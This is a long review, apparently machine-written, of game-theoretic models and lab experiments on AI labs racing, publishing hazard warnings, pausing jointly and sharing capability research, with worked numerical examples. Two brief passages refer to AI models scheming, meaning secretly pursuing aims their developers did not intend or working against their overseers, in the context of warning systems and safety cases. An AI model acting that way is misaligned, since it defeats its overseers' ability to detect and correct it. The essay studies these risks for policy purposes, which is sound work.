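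Until the reward b reaches 6.6, raising it therefore increases both the number of warnings and the chance that each one leads to pursuit, while the rival's belief about the sender stays the same. Doubling b doubles both, so the overall chance of pursuit quadruples. If rivals differ in how much they lose by accelerating, the belief rises with the reward, but by less than it would if they didn't react.

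A regulator who checked only whether published warnings were accurate and came from the usual mix of labs would miss the race speeding up. Ding suggests comparing public warnings with an outside body's confidential logs of all evaluations. The rival's reaction is also hard to measure, because an observer would need to know what the rival had planned before the warning and to distinguish a push for new capabilities from a move to give defenders more access to existing ones.

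More warnings improve safety, while more pursuit reduces it. In the example, each warning lets defenders cut the chance of an industry-wide accident by 3 percentage points, while pursuit raises it by 4 points. The table compares four levels of b with a case where labs cannot warn, in which the chance of an accident is 3.6%. The middle columns cover only labs that have found a hazard.

| Return to reporting (b) | Advanced labs that warn | Other labs that warn | Warnings that lead to pursuit | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
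|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.75 (no outside reward)** | 3.4% | 5.3% | 11.4% | −0.020 |
| **2.475** | 11.3% | 17.5% | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| **4** | 18.2% | 28.3% | 60.6% | −0.024 |
| **7** | 33.3% | 50.0% | 100% | +0.077 |

Without an outside reward, voluntary warnings always lower accident risk in this model. The lab's only reason to warn is to avoid an accident that would hurt it. If it expected pursuit to add more risk than defenders removed, it would stay silent, because publishing would take resources, help its rival and increase the lab's own danger.

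The guarantee fails if the lab gains from warning in some other way. Ding mentions that a lab may get publicity or legal protection for reporting, or that its warning may protect its own users while pursuit endangers people whose losses the lab doesn't bear. Few real warnings bring no such gains. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing". If publicity was even part of the motive, the guarantee doesn't cover that warning.

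Some reward can still be useful, because a lab ignores other people's losses and so warns too rarely. In the example, accident risk is lowest when b is 2.475, of which 1.725 is reward. Once b passes 4.95, more than three-quarters of warnings lead to pursuit, and the warnings do more harm than good. Warnings can do net harm only if pursuit adds more risk than a warning removes. A lab with enough to lose in an accident needs no reward. The lab in the example would lose 25, and with everything else unchanged, that loss would have to reach 140 before reward stopped helping.

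When b is below 1, as it is here without a reward, there is also an equilibrium in which no lab warns, because each expects its rival to take any warning as proof of an advanced lead and accelerate. Ding considers this equilibrium unstable. Less advanced labs have more to gain by warning, so the rival should attribute an unexpected warning to one of them. This argument relies on sophisticated reasoning by the rival, and a weaker standard test from game theory does not rule out the equilibrium.

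Compulsory publication does worse than any of the voluntary cases in the table. If every lab had to publish every hazard it found, 70% of the reports would come from advanced labs and the rival would always accelerate, so accident risk would rise by 0.2 points using Ding's numbers. If the same reports went only to defenders, accident risk would fall by 0.6 points. Compulsory rules might also change which tests labs choose to run.

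Ding leaves out direct news of progress, such as benchmark scores published alongside a warning. With b at 4, revealing the lab's stage would help in this example. The rival would accelerate only after warnings from advanced labs, which would warn 8.3% of the time. Other labs could warn without causing it to accelerate. Accident risk would fall by 0.048 points, twice as much as when the rival has to guess the stage.

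### A confidential channel beside the public one

Suppose the lab can also report to defenders in confidence, without the rival knowing. This reaches fewer defenders and cuts accident risk by 2 points instead of 3, so the lab's return is 3.75 instead of 4. An advanced lab that publishes instead gains 0.25 but may lose 3 to pursuit, so it is indifferent when the chance of pursuit is 0.25/3, or 8.3%. If the chance were higher, all advanced labs would report in confidence, and the rival would have no reason to react to the public warnings that remained. If it were lower, all advanced labs would publish, and the rival would always accelerate.

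With the extra channel, pursuit thus follows 8.3% of public warnings, down from 60.6%. About a third of the advanced labs that report do so in confidence, and a public warning is still 60% likely to come from an advanced lab. Across both channels, 31% of advanced labs with a hazard now report it, compared with 33% of other labs with a hazard. Accident risk falls by 0.159 points, compared with 0.024 without the extra channel.

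Most of this improvement comes from undoing harm caused by the outside reward. The reward makes up 3.25 of b when b is 4. Ding's formulas give the following reductions in accident risk, in percentage points, with and without the reward.

| Channels available | No outside reward | Outside reward of 3.25 |
|---|---|---|
| **Public only** | 0.020 | 0.024 |
| **Confidential only** | 0.017 | 0.125 |
| **Both** | 0.024 | 0.159 |

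Without a reward, adding the confidential channel helps only a little, and replacing public warnings with it is slightly worse than changing nothing. The sixfold gain also requires a confidential report to earn the same outside reward as a public one. A government could provide that reward through a subsidy, but publicity can't provide it because the report is confidential. If a confidential report earned less than about 1.7, compared with the full reward of 3.25, labs would not use the channel, and pursuit would stay at 60.6%.

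Mehta's proposed clearinghouse could serve as such a channel. Among other things, it would pass early signs that a model was working against its overseers to an independent group that works on loss of control. Defenders can patch a flaw in a browser, but they may be able to do less about this kind of danger. If only slower development would reduce the danger, a report that never reaches the rival does much less to reduce it.

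### Warnings that rivals do not believe

In Ding's model, the rival never doubts that the hazard is real. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* considers rivals that suspect the warnings are exaggerated. Both labs in that model can disclose their evidence and act on it, which is closer to a joint slowdown than Ding's, where one lab warns and the other reacts.

A rival that believes the warning may still not act, because the labs in this model set their threshold for action too high. The paper calls this a "hysteresis trap", after the tendency of some systems to stay the same long past a change in conditions. Bova and colleagues similarly list competition between labs as one thing that can stop decision-makers from acting on a good estimate of danger. Better evidence would not remove a lab's fear of falling behind, but an assurance that the other lab would also act might.

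Distrust is a separate problem, and a lab can cause it without saying anything false, by showing its rival only its most alarming results. The paper proposes a simplified way of scoring warnings to assess how well current early warning systems resist such manipulation. The scoring method is based on a published safety case about scheming, which is when an AI model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend.

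A lab's warning is probably most credible to rivals with models of similar power, because they could almost verify it themselves. These rivals are also in the best position to catch up, so the labs that believe the warning are the most likely to pursue the lab that issued it. A lab far behind is less of a competitive threat but has more reason to suspect a trick.

A sender could convince a doubtful rival by sharing more of its evidence, but that may also reveal more of its progress. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) raises a similar concern that states working on a shared risk may disclose sensitive information to a rival or advance dangerous capabilities. An independent evaluator could confirm a hazard without revealing the methods behind it. This would help with distrust but not with pursuit, because the rival in Ding's model fully accepts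 the evidence and still accelerates.

### Pursuit and a joint pause

The rival in Ding's model can only keep its pace or accelerate, so the model can't show a warning leading to a pause. This biases the comparison towards keeping the rival uninformed. Both papers also study signaling games, in which players infer what others know from what those others disclose, and neither derives a pause threshold of the kind found in global games.

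In the two-lab pause game, a warning would make the rival more willing to pause by revealing danger, but less willing if it also reveals that the sender is ahead. Suppose a warning raises the rival's estimate of the danger, θ, from 0.4 to 0.6. The rival then needs to be 47% sure that the sender will pause before it pauses too, down from 53%. But if the warning also convinces the rival that continuing alone is worth 0.3 more than it thought, because it has a lead to catch up with, the threshold rises to 58%, so the warning makes a pause harder even though the rival fully believes it.

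Ding's argument for private channels applies to reports that the rival never sees, but club sharing gives the warning to the rival and may leave out the defenders. If labs had to report every hazard to each other and to nobody else, the rival in the example would always accelerate and accident risk would rise by 0.8 points. Members would have to slow down together in response to enough of those warnings to offset the increase. Project Glasswing was an intermediate case because some of its defenders were also rivals.

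How much a rival accelerates also depends on whether the hazard deters it. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the shared harm cancels out of each racer's decision, so a worse catastrophe only widens the range of conditions in which racers deploy at an expected loss. If the hazard in Ding's example likewise did not deter the rival, the rival would need to be only 30% sure that the sender was advanced before accelerating, and with b at 4 it would accelerate after every warning.

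The same paper proposes making racers share the winner's prize, which would weaken the rival's incentive to pursue without hiding the warning from anyone. In Ding's example, no warning would lead to pursuit if catching up with an advanced lab were worth slightly less to the rival, 8.5 instead of 10.

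## Theory: races in which labs watch each other's progress

A warning reveals a lab's progress only indirectly. Labs also learn about each other's progress directly from benchmark scores and product releases, and during a pause they would look for signs that their rivals had stopped. Such information can change how hard a lab races even if it isn't about danger.

### Knowing who is ahead

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that knowing more about rivals can make a race more dangerous. In their model, each team has a capability, x, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest x − s builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the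 enmity between the teams. No team can pause, but s measures restraint because more safety slows a team down.

With two teams, if neither knows its own or the other's capability, both choose a safety level of s = µ/(2e), capped at 1, which is full safety. A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses x/(1 + e), with the same cap, so weaker teams cut more corners. If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, because any more caution would give the other team a reason to cut its own safety and overtake. These formulas give the following chances of disaster.

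| Enmity (e) and range of capability (µ) | Neither capability known | Each team knows its own | Both capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **e = 1, µ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **e = 1, µ = 4** | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| **e = 0.5, µ = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **e = 0.5, µ = 2** | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is always safest but would be hard to arrange. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were close to complete ignorance in 2013 because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Labs that can compare their models on shared tests know much more, so the practical choice is between private and public information.

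When capabilities are private, a disaster requires the winner, and therefore every team, to be weak, whereas when they are public it is enough for the top two teams to be close. As µ grows and capability matters more, the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close, so secrecy becomes safer. Public information is safer in the third row, where µ and enmity are both low.

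The team with the highest score always wins in this model, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race. The paper is about states, but the same reasoning applies to labs. Its decisiveness parameter, m, sets how much a lead improves the odds of winning. At m = 6, a competitor whose score is 0.1 higher wins 65% of the time.

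In their main example, where µ is 1.44 and e is 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above about 6, and safer when m is lower. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private information. Public and private information lead to the same risk at both extremes of m. When m is close to zero, cutting corners helps so little that everyone chooses full safety. At the other extreme, where luck plays no part, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 49% chance of disaster in both cases.

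### Close races and lopsided ones

The effect of public information depends heavily on whether it shows that a race is close or lopsided. At m = 6 and e = 0.9, the payoffs used by Emery-Xu and colleagues imply that two labs that know they are exactly level both choose a safety of 2/(m × e), or 0.37, so the chance of disaster is 63%. If both know that one of them leads by 1, the leader chooses full safety. The laggard cuts its safety to 0.30 but wins only 15% of the time, so the chance of disaster is 10%.

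A close race becomes less dangerous if luck matters more. At m = 3, labs that know they are level choose a safety of 0.74, and the chance of disaster falls to 26%. Labs with private information adjust more slowly because each still has to allow for a rival just behind it, so public information is safer when m is low.

Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. If labs advance mainly by scaling up known methods, a public ranking that shows them nearly tied may therefore do harm.

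News of a large gap isn't always reassuring. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy risky technologies, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds back unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work by Stafford and others in which a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* similarly describes a leader that pauses out of caution while the laggard races to overtake it.

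The models also differ on whether the loser's technology can cause a disaster too. If it can, each competitor bears more of the consequences of the other's carelessness and has less reason to be careful itself. When winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety and e is 0.9, competitors who don't know anyone's capability, including their own, choose 45% less safety than when only the winner's choice counts.

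Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with Cold War races. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States learned that it was in a close race and put its own satellite into orbit within four months. In the missile race, American officials could not see Soviet capabilities and believed they were far behind, so they built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. These cases are weak evidence for the model because there is only one for each combination of gap and secrecy, and the missile race shows the effect of a false belief as much as the effect of secrecy.

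### Stopping when a rival can see it

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, competitors choose their level of safety once and can't respond to each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh instead let two firms decide at every moment whether to stop for good. Each firm's progress raises its own profits and lowers its rival's. It also adds to the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and that risk disappears once both have stopped.

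If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends at a bounded level of technology. It goes at least as far as a monopolist would go, but no further than the point where a firm would stop even if it believed its rival's technology would stay frozen. At that ceiling, getting further ahead of a stationary rival is no longer worth the risk, so if one firm stops, the other stops too. Each firm knows this, so neither has to fear stopping first. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a monopolist would stop at a technology level of 1.9, and the ceiling is 3.5. News that a rival has stopped can therefore end a race, but possibly well beyond the point where a monopolist would have stopped.

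When a firm notices only after a delay that its rival has stopped, the firm that stops first loses profits as the other pulls ahead, and it is still exposed to disaster until the other notices and stops too. If the delay is long enough, neither firm will stop first, so both keep racing forever.

The detection delay needed to sustain racing depends heavily on the payoffs. Suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate of 0.5 from its own progress and shrink at a rate of 0.25 from its rival's. The firms discount the future at a rate of 0.1, and racing brings disaster after one unit of time on average. Racing forever is then an equilibrium only if a firm takes more than 15 units, on average, to notice that its rival has stopped. The threshold is this high because the firms value a safe future so much that even a small chance of reaching it is worth stopping for. If the discount rate is 0.3 and disaster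 takes 1.7 units on average, the threshold falls to 2.3 units.

If detection is fast enough, every equilibrium ends in a stop. The firms may still go somewhat past the ceiling, because each would rather stop second. The expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the detection delay.

### Three zones of trust

A lab may also doubt that its rival would stop, whatever the rival saw. Fudenberg and Koh model this doubt by giving each firm a probability, p, that its rival is responsive; an unresponsive rival never stops.

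Responsive firms can both stop at an agreed time, or one can stop first and count on the other to follow. With an agreed time, each firm is tempted to keep going until it has proof that its rival has stopped. Waiting for proof protects the firm if its rival turns out to be unresponsive. If the rival has stopped, the firm's only loss is the extra risk it runs before it finds out. Stopping first takes more trust in these examples, because the firm is exposed until its rival notices.

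The equilibria differ across three zones of trust. When trust is low, every equilibrium is an endless race. When it is intermediate, an immediate joint stop and an endless race are both equilibria. When it is high, it is worthwhile for a firm to stop first, which limits the probability that two responsive firms race forever. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to the two sets of payoffs above, with an average detection delay of 2 units.

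| | Low trust | Intermediate trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Discount rate 0.1, disaster after 1 unit on average** | p below 9% | 9% to 17% | above 17% |
| **Discount rate 0.3, disaster after 1.7 units on average** | p below 64% | 64% to 90% | above 90% |

Firms need very little trust when disaster is imminent and they care a lot about the future, but a great deal when the danger is lower and they are less patient. Even in the high zone, the guarantee can be weak. With the payoffs in the second row and p at 95%, the chance that two responsive firms race forever could be as high as 21%.

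Faster detection makes stopping first safer, because the rival follows sooner, but it also makes an agreed stop harder to sustain, because each lab loses less by waiting for proof. With the payoffs in the first row and p at about 8%, an agreed stop is possible as long as detection takes more than 2.3 units on average. If detection takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium is an endless race. A lab has enough reason to stop first only when detection takes less than 0.56 units. Better monitoring could thus break up an agreed pause before it became fast enough to support a pause started by a single lab. If p is below about 5%, no speed of detection helps.

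These results assume that stopping is permanent. A lab that pauses can usually start again, so a rival also has to worry about whether the pause will last.

### Keeping pace with safety research

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops this assumption and lets two firms change speed at any time. Safety research sets a safe level of capability, which rises at a constant rate g, slower than a firm can advance at full speed. Disaster is possible only when the more capable firm is above the safe level. The firms can race at full speed forever, or pace themselves by advancing together at rate g. If one firm is behind, it may race until it catches up.

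In one example, a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 from its own progress and shrink at a rate of 1 from its rival's, and g is half of full speed. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger of racing as an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as unattractive as the actual danger does. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing isn't. Between 0.5 and 1, both are equilibria. Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium but racing isn't.

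The lower cutoff is (1 − g) times the rate at which profits grow when both firms advance (here 2 − 1). Below it, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, and either can guarantee itself at least the racing payoff by racing, whatever its rival does. The upper cutoff is (1 − g) times the rate at which a firm's profits grow from its own progress (here 2). Above it, a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because a period without danger is worth more to the firm than the part of its lead that it loses.

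Even firms that follow the pacing strategy will race on if safety research is already too far behind, because waiting for it to catch up would mean a long period of lost growth and continued danger. An alarming test result may therefore fail to prompt a slowdown that it would have prompted earlier.

### Hidden models

Labs often use their most capable models internally before outsiders know what the models can do. Anthropic's staff worked with Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company published its results. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. By the time the rival can respond, a firm that secretly races has gained a lead of (1 − g) times the lag, which it may keep permanently.

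In the example above, with a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard whenever capability exceeds the safe level, their formula gives the longest lag at which joint pacing can last.

| Hazard | Longest lag that allows pacing (units of time) |
|---|---|
| **0.4** | None (pacing fails at any lag) |
| **0.6** | 0.09 |
| **0.8** | 0.35 |
| **0.9** | 0.61 |
| **1 or more** | Any lag |

At a hazard of 0.6, disaster takes 1.7 units of time on average once firms are above the safe level, so firms would have to reveal their models within about a twentieth of that time. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator embedded in each lab could shorten the lag. But in this version of the model, joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag, so openness about internal models makes pacing possible without guaranteeing it.

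The theoretical model may understate the problem because it assumes that an unreleased AI model creates neither profit nor danger. If a hidden AI model speeds up its developer's research, the developer could gain a larger lead from the same lag.

### How these zones differ from those of a global game

Like Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two-lab pause game has a middle zone in which a joint pause and a joint race are both equilibria. In the pause game, small private errors in the labs' tests lead both labs to a single cutoff. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms know the hazard exactly, so the model does not determine which outcome occurs in the middle zone, and the result depends on what the firms expect of each other.

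The lower boundary also has a different meaning. At θ = −1.5, below the pause game's middle zone, two labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 from a joint pause and 2.5 from a joint race, but both race because each does better by continuing whatever the other does. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can sustain joint pacing whenever it is worth at least as much as joint racing, provided that each sees at once when the other speeds up and can respond. Being able to watch each other thus turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, though hidden models partly undo this. Better tests of danger can't make the same change unless their results change the payoffs.

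Nobody seems to have combined the two approaches by giving firms in a pacing model private tests of the hazard. A lab that saw its rival speed up might then be unable to tell whether the rival had broken an understanding or had received a reassuring test result. Sharing results could help labs avoid racing because of an honest disagreement about the hazard.

### Publishing the research itself

Labs could go further and publish their capability research, so that rivals can use it as well as see how far they have got. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines this in a model of three labs. The model covers a takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research. Reaching the end of this period earlier improves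 a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but faster research adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would leave every lab with nothing.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labs race** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Labs choose separately, but speed does not affect the prize** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **A common rule sets one share for all labs** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

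Gan finds that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published every capability finding immediately. Their research would then advance a single shared frontier, so no lab could improve its chance of winning the prize by moving faster. When labs race, each counts only a third of the catastrophe risk that its own research adds. With a shared frontier, a lab's research brings forward everyone's arrival and raises everyone's risk in the same proportion, so each lab weighs speed against danger as the group would.

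The prize accounts for most of the incentive to race. In the model, a total hazard of 1.39 corresponds to the 75% chance of catastrophe. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the total hazard by about 0.083, and the prize accounts for 0.075 of that. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. Monitoring labs' safety spending would leave the prize in place, as would the safety audits in the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed.

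The exact numbers deserve little weight. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set the importance of speed so that racing labs use half their computing power for capability research. The 69-month figure follows from those choices and several others. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. In the model, labs choose one research share for the whole period and cannot change how much they spend on safety. The common rule maximizes the labs' joint payoff, which excludes losses to everyone else.

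The result about publication also requires labs to share everything immediately. If they publish after a delay, each has a head start for that long, and some of the incentive to race returns. With the fitted numbers, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Private research outside the shared frontier would have the same effect on the incentive to race.

Foreign rivals are a bigger problem for the proposal. Gan notes that published findings would reach them too, but leaves this out of the model. A foreign lab could use everything the others published while keeping its own discoveries secret. It would have little reason to slow down, and the labs that published would again have a competitor to beat. Gan's result therefore applies only if every serious competitor takes part, or if the labs can share findings without letting outsiders see them.

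### Why the models disagree about openness

Suppose a benchmark shows that two labs are exactly level. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, both labs then cut their safety as far as they can, because they choose only once and the smallest advantage wins. Ding's model of pursuit is similar in that the lab that sends a warning can't respond when its rival accelerates.

The pacing firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model could use the same benchmark results to confirm that neither had secretly pulled ahead. This makes it safer to keep pacing, because each can respond if the other later speeds up. In Gan's model, the benchmark would have no effect, because it reveals the labs' progress but not their methods.

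Partial openness could be worse than either secrecy or full publication. If labs publish enough for laggards to catch up but withhold enough to compete for a small lead, they turn a lopsided race into a close one. This danger follows from the models of Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. when leads are decisive, but Gan's model can't show it because its labs start out identical.

The best-fitting model depends largely on whether a lab can respond before its rival's lead becomes decisive, and that may change during a race. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half only 3. A lab that took six weeks to discover that its rival had broken a pause might still have time to respond early in the scenario, but near the end those six weeks could be half of the remaining time.

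## Experiments: how people use public and private signals

Game theorists usually assume that players can work out what others will do, often over many steps of reasoning. Economists have tested this assumption by having people, mostly students, play games for money. In several of these experiments, as in a pause among companies, joining is worthwhile only if enough others join, though none of them studies such a pause directly.

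### Where groups of fifteen drew the line

*The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) reports the main test of global games. An earlier working paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2002), describes the same experiment in more detail. The 345 participants were students in Frankfurt and Barcelona, who played in groups of 15. Each chose between a safe action, which earned 20 or 50 points, and a risky action, which earned Y points if enough of the group chose it and nothing otherwise. Y ranged from 10 to 90, and when it was higher, fewer players had to choose the risky action for it to succeed. For AI labs, the risky action would be pausing and Y would be the danger.

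In 13 sessions, every player saw the exact value of Y. In the other 12, each player saw only a private signal within 10 points of Y. Players made ten choices in each of 16 rounds, and after each round they learned the true values of Y and how many players had taken the risky action.

Most people used thresholds. Among first-time players, 92% of strategies took the safe action below some value and the risky action above it. About 11 of the 15 players in a group used a threshold in the first round, and at least 13 did in the last four rounds.

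The table compares two theoretical thresholds with the thresholds above which the risky action succeeded in the experiment. At Y = 50, the risky action needed five players to succeed in the easier version and eight in the harder one. Only two groups played the easier version under each information condition, so the rows for that version are less reliable.

| Safe payment and version | Best threshold for the players | Theory, private signals | Observed, private signals | Observed, public information |
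|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20, easier** | 20 | 32.4 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| **20, harder** | 20 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 40.5 |
| **50, easier** | 50 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 51.6 |
| **50, harder** | 50 | 66.0 | 54.7 | 52.8 |

Thresholds rose when the safe payment was larger or the risky action needed more players, as the theory of global games predicts. But when the safe payment was 50, players took the risky action at much lower values than predicted. After allowing for other differences between sessions, thresholds were 2.45 points lower with public information than with private signals, which made the risky action about 3 percentage points more likely to succeed.

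Heinemann and colleagues conclude that outcomes were about as predictable with public information as with private signals. In the harder version with a safe payment of 20, groups that saw Y could in theory have settled on any threshold from 20 to 76, but the nine first-time groups all settled between about 33 and 48. The ten groups with private signals settled between about 38 and 50, a range nearly as wide. This is some reassurance that an accurate public report would not leave labs equally able to settle on a pause or a race. However, the working paper notes that random errors in private signals and self-fulfilling expectations might both matter more in smaller groups, and it leaves open which would make outcomes harder to predict.

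Earlier success seemed to help groups coordinate. Some groups first played with a safe payment of 50, where the risky action needed fewer people to succeed at the relevant values of Y. When the safe payment was later 20, these groups used thresholds about 5 points lower. Labs that had already managed a small joint step, such as delaying a release, might also find a pause easier.

No group in the experiment settled on a threshold that required more than 12 of its 15 members. In earlier experiments by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, a good outcome required everyone to take part, and pairs reached it but groups of 14 to 16 did not. The small number of frontier labs should therefore help, but a pause may need all of them.

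Heinemann and colleagues also searched for the simple rule that best fit the choices. With public information, players behaved roughly as if they thought each of the others had a two-thirds chance of taking the risky action. In the two-lab pause game, that belief would lower the cutoff from 0.5 to 0. Because the researchers selected the rule for its fit, they do not treat it as a fair test against theories chosen in advance. In a later study of unequal players, *An Experimental Test of the Global-Game Selection in Coordination Games*, Heinemann (2023) also found that a global-game equilibrium fitted worse than simpler models, in which people reason only a few steps ahead or treat every number of participants as equally likely.

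### More accurate private signals

In that experiment, the players with public information also had exact information, unlike those with private information. The small drop in thresholds could have come from the information being public or from it being exact.

Szkup and Trevino, in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, varied the accuracy of private signals. They recruited 202 New York University undergraduates, paired each with the same partner for 50 rounds, and offered them a risky action that cost 18. The action returned θ, the unknown state, if θ was at least 100, or if θ was above 0 and both partners chose the action. θ had a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 50. The following thresholds come from the 144 students who were not asked about their beliefs.

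| Standard deviation of the signal error | Threshold in theory | Observed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **0 (both see θ)** | Anything from 18 to 100 | 22.1 |
| **1** | 35.3 | 27.6 |
| **10** | 28.3 | 40.2 |
| **20** | 18.7 | 35.8 |

In theory, players with poor signals should rely on the favorable average of 50 and take the risky action readily, while players with better signals should give the average less weight and be more cautious. The students did roughly the opposite. Those with the most accurate signals had a lower threshold for taking the risky action than the two groups with noisier signals, whose thresholds did not differ significantly from each other. When both partners saw θ exactly, over 77% used a threshold of 18, the best one for the pair.

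Szkup and Trevino asked other students what they expected their partner to do. With accurate signals, students overestimated the chance that their partner would take the risky action, and with noisy signals they underestimated it. Their average estimates of the state, θ, were accurate, especially when the signal error was 1 or 10, so they seem to have confused being sure about the state with being sure about each other. Pairs with the most accurate signals benefited from this, earning an average of 34.5 tokens a round, compared with 23.6 under equilibrium play.

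If lab executives think the same way, better in-house tests could make a pause more likely even when nobody shares results, although in the simplest global game better private tests don't change the cutoff. But each student knew that their partner's signal was as accurate as their own, and a lab may have little idea how good its rivals' tests are. Labs might get some of this benefit by publishing their testing methods and error rates while keeping the results private.

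### How much weight a public signal gets

Cornand and Heinemann (2010), in *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games*, gave 288 participants in Strasbourg a public and a private signal together, which neither of the previous experiments did. Labs would have both kinds of signal if they had run their own tests and also read a rival's report. The game is a two-player version of Morris and Shin's, where r is again the weight on matching the other player.

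Each pair saw one common signal, and each player also saw a private one. All the signals had errors of up to 10 points in either direction, so a player who weighed them only by accuracy would give the common signal a weight of 0.5. The computer formed new pairs every round. The table gives the average weight players put on the common signal. Where the researchers split the data into halves, it uses the second half of the rounds. In the last six sessions, players faced the treatments in a different order.

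| Weight on matching the other player (r) | Weight in equilibrium | Observed, first 12 sessions | Observed, last 6 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| **0.25** | 0.57 | 0.52 | Not tested |
| **0.5** | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| **1** | 1 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

People overreacted to the public signal, but much less than equilibrium predicts. At r = 0.5, the extra weight they gave it was only a fifth to two-fifths of the predicted amount, and it did not move towards equilibrium over 20 or 30 rounds. In a questionnaire afterwards, 38% of participants volunteered that the public signal was a better guide to what the other player would do. The published version of the paper, Cornand and Heinemann (2013), concludes that players underestimate how much a public signal reveals about others' beliefs.

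The pattern is close to what two steps of reasoning would produce. A player at the first step weights the signals by accuracy alone, and a player at the second step responds to someone who does that. This counts against the argument that a weak public report can be worse than none. In the earlier example, such a report raised the loss from 0.25 to 0.31. If the labs used two steps of reasoning, they would give the report a weight of 0.32 instead of 0.50, and the loss would fall to 0.22. Cornand and Heinemann prove that with such players, a more precise public signal always helps in Morris and Shin's model.

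Some people may pay too little attention to a public report to overreact to it. In *Double Overreaction in Beauty-Contests With Information Acquisition* (Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand, 2019), participants again reacted less strongly than predicted, partly because they paid too little attention to the public disclosures. A result deep in a long system card may also get too little attention.

The common signal helped most when players earned points only for matching each other. In three sessions with this rule, players who had only private signals averaged 10 points out of a possible 100. The same players later averaged 88 points when they also had a common signal. Practice may explain some of this gain, but the gain is so large that practice probably doesn't explain all of it.

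### A catastrophe with a known or unknown threshold

A lab deciding whether to pause might be unsure how bad a catastrophe would be, or what level of capability would cause it. In an experiment published in 2012, Barrett and Dannenberg found that uncertainty about the size of the loss did not affect cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold for disaster made cooperation collapse.

Their next experiment, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), measured how much uncertainty this takes. It divided 500 students in Magdeburg into 50 groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed too few chips, every member lost €15. The number needed averaged 150 in all five treatments,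 but in four of them players chose without knowing the exact number.

| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| **150** | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| **145 to 155** | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| **140 to 160** | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| **135 to 165** | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| **100 to 200** | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 treatment each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. In the 140–160 treatment, all ten groups suffered the loss.

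The change is sharp because widening the range of possible thresholds can push a chip's value to its buyer below its €1 cost. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 10 chips, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of losing €15 by a tenth. That chip is worth €1.55 to the player who buys it, including the €0.05 return. If the range is 20 chips, the same chip is worth only €0.80, so each player does better by leaving it to someone else. The game changes from a coordination game to a prisoner's dilemma when the range exceeds 15.8 chips, the break-even point.

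This suggests that labs need to know fairly precisely where the danger begins, but don't need a precise estimate of the harm. But if the loss were €30, the break-even range would double to about 32 chips, so evidence that a catastrophe would be much worse than labs had assumed could make up for some uncertainty about the threshold.

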